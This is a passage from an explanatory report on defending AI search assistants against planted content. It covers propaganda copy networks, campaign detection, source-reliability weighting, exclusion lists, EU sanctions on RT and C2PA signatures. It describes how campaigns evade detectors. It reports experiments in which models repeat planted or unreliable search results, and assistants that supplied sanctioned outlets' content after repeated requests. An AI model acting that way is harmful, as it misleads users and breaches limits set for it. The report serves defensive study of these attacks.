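| Every page counts | 4 | 6 |
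| Copies count once | 4 | 4 |
| Copies count once, and so do pages with the same owner | 4 | 2 |

If the assistant counts origins, the warning wins again. None of the voting methods above groups pages by origin, so the example shows how such a rule would work but not how well it would do in practice.

Honest publishers also copy each other. If the four warnings came from newspapers that reprinted one news agency's report, they too would count as one, and "safe" would win two to one. The assistant would then need another basis for trusting the agency over the maker.

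The common origin can be hard to find. A program could group Pravda's copies by the source they name, but CopyCop removes such references. A search for near-copies would also miss most of CopyCop's network, because few of its articles share most of their sentences. Ownership can be just as hard to establish, as it was for the Pravda sites.

### Signs of a campaign

Some signs of manipulation appear only across many pages. The posts from the Fudan team's test purchase, for example, all went up within half an hour, and the Bilibili network repeated one client's slogan across many accounts. A detector that checks each page separately might miss these patterns, but a search engine could detect them by comparing posting times, wording and account histories.

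Liu and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns, but these signals have not yet been tested as filters. A useful test would have to include honest bursts of similar posts, such as those that follow a product launch or the discovery of a security flaw.

Most assistants would need data from publishing platforms to use these signals, because the snippets a model receives don't include an account's posting history. Only a company that runs both an assistant and a publishing platform, such as ByteDance, could easily combine the two. Promoters could adapt by spreading their posts over several weeks and varying the wording, but that would make campaigns slower and more expensive.

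### Comparing finished reports

The last place to catch planted text is the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues compared each report that named their invented product with a report on the same question written without the planted text. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 for Co-STORM, while clean reports within the same topic averaged only 0.72 when compared with each other. The other two agents showed the same pattern, so a check for unusual reports would not have flagged the ones that named the product.

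The comparison exaggerates how well the manipulated reports blend in. Each manipulated report answered the same question as the clean report it was compared with, while the clean reports compared with each other answered different versions of the question and would naturally vary more. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline. The conclusion probably still holds, because the attack typically changes a sentence or two in a report of about 500 words.

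A real assistant wouldn't have a clean report to compare against either, since its only search results would be the ones that contain the planted text. It could instead check each recommendation against the other sources. In the SafeGEO shopping tests, having the model check claims this way before ranking products cut the success rate of manipulated texts from 78% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 80% to 50% for Gemma.

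## Source ratings, exclusion lists and provenance labels

An assistant can also judge a page by who published it. It can exclude a site, give it less weight, or use it and tell the reader where the claim came from.

### Multiplying relevance by reliability

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one of the simplest kinds of source weighting. An ordinary RAG system ranks pages by how close they are in meaning to the question. The researchers multiplied this similarity by a number for the type of source:

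*score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type*

The reliability values were set by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

Suppose someone asks whether a little-known antivirus program is safe. The similarities here are invented:

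| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post by a user who found that the program installs adware | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| The maker's advertisement on a blog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A newspaper's test of the program | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| General government advice on antivirus software | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same advertisement as a paid article in a newspaper | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

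Weighting moves the newspaper's test above the blog advertisement, as intended. But it also puts the Reddit post, which answers the question best, below government advice that never mentions the program. And the advertisement comes first if the maker pays a newspaper to print it.

The researchers tried the formula on 120 health documents, ten of which contained misleading claims written for the test. Across ten questions, weighting raised the average share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. It had much less effect on the misleading documents, which took 16 of the 50 top-five places without weighting and 14 with it. Their number fell for four questions and rose for two, and at least one still reached the top five for every question.

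This is a poor result, given that the test was made favourable by accurately labelling every misleading document as AI-generated or user-generated. With these weights, a user's post needs more than twice the similarity of a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it. The collection may have had too few good documents on some topics to fill five places. The researchers also found that documents with falsely high labels were harder to keep out.

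A system could learn the reliability values instead. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes one that adjusts each source's score based on user feedback. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the score affects the ranking. But someone who asks whether a program is safe often can't tell whether the answer was right, and a campaign could submit its own feedback.

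### Do models take the source into account?

Language models already favour some sources without any formula. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers that had equivalent content but different named sources. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain sources.

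Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Others are harder to defend, such as models often judging an outlet differently depending on whether it was described by its age in years or by the corresponding year it was "established in".

Models also don't always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that people could exploit this with deceptive names. Telling the models to ignore their source preferences mostly didn't work.

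In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models gave a claim more weight if it came with any source, even a random username. The results also suggest why repetition can outweigh a preference for government sources. The models' preferences shifted by an average of 34 percentage points when two social media accounts each repeated a claim, by 30 when one account said the same thing twice, and by 6 when the claim appeared once with both accounts named above it.

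The models seem to have responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it, so merging copies before the model reads them should remove much of the effect. Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Retraining one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the repetition effect by up to 79%. The tests used multiple-choice questions about invented people and places, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary answers.

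A model that can rate sources correctly may still repeat claims from bad ones. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models one untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction or an unsigned conspiracy text, along with 15 irrelevant ones. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if they weren't confident. Every model still gave the untrustworthy document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time, although all of them could identify the better kinds of source when asked directly.

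The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. The harder task, which had no such document, resembles a data void. Reasoning models generally did better, but the models tested are now old.

More recent models have a similar weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote search results to give plausible wrong answers, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated it about half the time. These four switched to the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching.

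Adding information about the source and its reliability helped only modestly. A plain "Low" reliability label worked somewhat better and reduced the problem in every model tested, but instructions to verify the results gave the best overall balance. The test is harsher than most real searches because the researchers altered the results instead of adding one bad page among good ones. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on labels alone. Ranking a doubtful page lower before the model sees it may work better. In the GEO Defender tests, reranking achieved far more than a warning.

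### Who rates the sites?

*High Level of Correspondence across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they largely agreed. The paper also combined the ratings into a single list covering 11,520 sites. The agreement suggests that an assistant company wouldn't get very different results by choosing another rater, though the raters could all be making the same mistakes. The ratings are for news, so they would help more with questions about a war than with questions about antivirus software.

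The companies say little about how they rate sites. When Nilsson-Julien asked about the Demos audit, OpenAI said it had teams working against low-credibility and covert influence operations, and Mistral said it was investing in detection and prevention. A source familiar with Anthropic said Claude is meant to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. None of them said which sites the assistants give less weight to, or how much less.

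### Does the EU's ban on Russian outlets cover assistants?

EU sanctions forbid "operators" from broadcasting content from RT, Sputnik and certain other Russian outlets, or helping others do so. In an informal email to online companies in March 2022, the European Commission (2022) said that search engines must not show users in the EU any links to RT or Sputnik, or short descriptions of their content. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists search engines, social media and hosting services among those covered. Neither document mentions AI assistants.

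A recent judgment makes it harder to argue that assistants are exempt from the ban. Three people in Germany faced criminal proceedings for putting RT videos on a free website funded by donations. The Commission had said that an operator must be engaged in commercial or professional activity, according to Global Sanctions (2026), a site that follows sanctions law. The EU's highest court found this too narrow and ruled on 2 July 2026 that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the banned content available (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today*, 2026).

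A company whose assistant summarises an RT article for a user in Berlin seems to fit that description. But this is an inference from a case about people who posted videos, and a court could treat an AI summary differently. The Commission also lets other media use extracts to inform people objectively about what the banned outlets say. It isn't clear whether this covers an assistant that quotes RT to rebut it.

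Most assistants haven't applied the ban consistently. The Insider reports that in the Reporters Without Borders test, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied content from the sanctioned outlets when asked. Gemini and Mistral's assistant resisted at first but supplied it after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Its refusal shows that an assistant can block such requests, though a request that names RT is the easiest kind to recognise.

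Assistants also send people to these outlets. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users* (2026) reports an estimate by Insight News Media that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate doesn't include people who read a chatbot's summary without clicking through to the site.

### New addresses and borrowed articles

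The Commission says the ban also covers new domains that the sanctioned outlets run or control, but filters usually block by web address. It points to lists kept by national regulators, which it calls "indicative and non-exhaustive", so a company that blocks every address on them may still miss some banned sites.

The Global Disinformation Index proposes a dynamic list of sites linked to hostile states, which its maintainers would presumably update as sites appear or move. It tested a list of 191 sites with Claude, comparing 34 answers written without the list with 34 written with it. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. But similar numbers of answers agreed with the false claim, 10 in one group and 13 in the other. The test showed no sign of a large benefit, though with so few answers it could have missed a moderate one.

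A likely explanation is that unlisted sites carried the same claims. The Pravda network republishes material from sanctioned outlets, and ChatGPT has cited an RT article through an Azerbaijani site. A list can be updated to include a mirror site once somebody finds it, but it can't easily deal with a respectable newspaper that repeats a Kremlin claim, as the SWARM test showed.

Developers can also remove banned sites from a model's training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this for an open model that covers 34 European languages. They used lists of domains banned for spreading propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in Russian in the remaining data. So they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed the groups whose keywords dealt with geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents.

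The second step doesn't depend on web addresses, so it can catch copies on unlisted sites. But it selects by subject rather than accuracy, so it must also have removed honest Russian-language writing about the war. It also wouldn't protect an assistant that adds web search to the model, because the search could retrieve the banned pages.

The opposite approach is to list the sites an assistant may use. DFRLab notes that Ukrainian civil society groups publish white lists of reliable media. A white list doesn't need updating whenever a new propaganda domain appears, but it excludes every honest site that nobody has assessed yet. This may be acceptable for war news, where a few dozen good outlets cover the main events, but it would work badly for restaurant recommendations.

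### What a digital signature proves

An assistant can tell who published a page from the site's address, but that information is easily lost when someone copies a photo, video or article elsewhere. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed a standard for keeping publisher information attached to the file. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the content and signs it, together with information such as when the file was made and how it was edited. If anyone later changes the content, the fingerprint no longer matches.

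A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that the signed content hasn't changed since. Connecting the key to a real organisation requires trusting whoever issued the certificate. Signatures would help against impersonation, such as the fake video attributed to the magazine *Le Point*. If *Le Point* signed all its videos, an assistant could treat an unsigned one in its name with suspicion. Signatures could also make source weighting harder to manipulate, since someone who falsely labels a document as coming from a ministry wouldn't have the ministry's key.

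The signature doesn't show that the content is true, that the publisher is independent, or that nobody paid for it. An antivirus maker could validly sign a false advertisement. Two CopyCop sites could sign their own versions of the same story with different keys. A missing signature proves little, because people can strip it out and most publishers never add one.

C2PA is mainly used for images, video and audio. Very little ordinary web text seems to carry a C2PA signature, and a sentence copied from a signed document into a Reddit comment normally loses it. An assistant that used only signed text would have almost no sources, so for now C2PA offers little protection against planted articles and comments.

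### Citations that few people open

Showing the source helps only if readers look at it. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults (*Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on Links When an AI Summary Appears in the Results*, 2025). When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Some people may have recognised a source's name without clicking, but few can have checked whether the source supported the answer.

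In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a large experiment in the United States, Li and Aral (2025) found that references made people trust AI answers more, even when the references were wrong or invented. Showing how confident the system was in its statements made people trust the answers less, whether the stated confidence was high or low. A label can therefore change how much readers trust an answer without helping them tell good information from bad.

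Most citations seem to match the text, but not all. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested several models on the same search results and found that, depending on the model, between 2.6% and 76% of answers came from snippets alone, without the model opening any page. Of the snippet-only answers checked for unfaithful citations, 6.4% had one, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Harder questions might account for some of the difference. Making assistants open the pages they cite is still a reasonable precaution, because so few readers will open those pages themselves.

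Naming a source in the sentence itself may be more useful than only linking to it. A reader who sees "The maker says the program is safe" knows who is making the claim without having to click. Neither the Pew study nor the trust experiment tested this wording.

### Who loses when assistants rate sources?

Source ratings favour established publishers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that assistants tended to cite pages from sites ranked higher than those in their search results as a whole. The paper uses the Tranco ranking, which measures popularity, though it describes the higher-ranked sites as more authoritative. Weighting sources by reputation could strengthen the tendency to cite higher-ranked sites, and a new site that nobody cites will struggle to earn a reputation.

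The formula that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested would make this worse for small languages. An honest local newspaper that no one has rated gets the "unknown" score of 0.35, less than the 0.40 for a Reddit comment. A fairer system would treat "unrated" as missing information and look for other evidence, such as named editors or corrections. But campaigns can fake some of this evidence, so treating unknown sites more generously also helps new propaganda sites.

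Ratings can also be politically biased. Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences for particular outlets helped explain the left lean that earlier research had found in their news recommendations. They suggest letting users see and adjust these preferences. This would make the bias visible, but it would also let users hear only from outlets they already agree with. A company could also publish its rating criteria and let outlets appeal. That would expose arbitrary decisions, though it wouldn't settle political disputes.

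Even a fair rating can be wrong for a particular question. Schuster and colleagues point out that institutions can serve special interests, and that people from marginalised groups may know more about their own situation than officials do. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A formula that always ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly put *Pravda* first.

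Excluding community sources may also discard useful knowledge. Blocking user-generated content caused little loss of quality in the test, but the measure used probably missed practical tips. An assistant could instead treat sources differently depending on the claim. It might use a Reddit post as evidence that one customer had trouble cancelling a subscription, but require an independent test before saying that a program is safe. This would keep some useful material while making the most damaging claims harder to plant.

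### When there are only bad sources

An exclusion list can leave an assistant unable to answer a question, or relying on unattributed copies of the excluded material. When Claude answered the question about the village of Volnoye, it had read the available reports, so it could warn that they all came from Russian state media. If a filter had removed the state outlets but missed an unattributed copy, Claude might have lost the best clue to the claim's origin.

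The Global Disinformation Index accepts the use of such sites, including sanctioned ones, if the assistant names them and makes clear that more reputable outlets haven't confirmed the claim. This informs readers well, but it may conflict with EU law if the answer links to a banned outlet or summarises its article. An assistant might instead say that it found the claim only in Russian state media, without a link or excerpt. Readers would still learn the key facts about the sourcing, but they would have no easy way to check them.

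As an alternative, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids in advance, so that assistants have something better to find. This is most practical when the questions are predictable. Election officials know that people will ask where to vote, and a testing laboratory could publish a short page on every new antivirus program, even if only to state that nobody has tested it yet. Filling a void in advance is much harder when someone creates it by inventing a story, and debunking the story later can backfire, as may have happened with the hot-dog champion.

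The same study proposes that search engines show a warning when a query falls in a data void and pass it on to the assistants that use their results. Search engines already show such banners, though inconsistently. The warning wouldn't require knowing who planted a page or why, but it would help only if the assistant took it into account, and the experiments with reliability labels suggest that models often won't. The company that runs the assistant could instead require a fixed sentence in the answer, such as "I found only the maker's own pages about this program."
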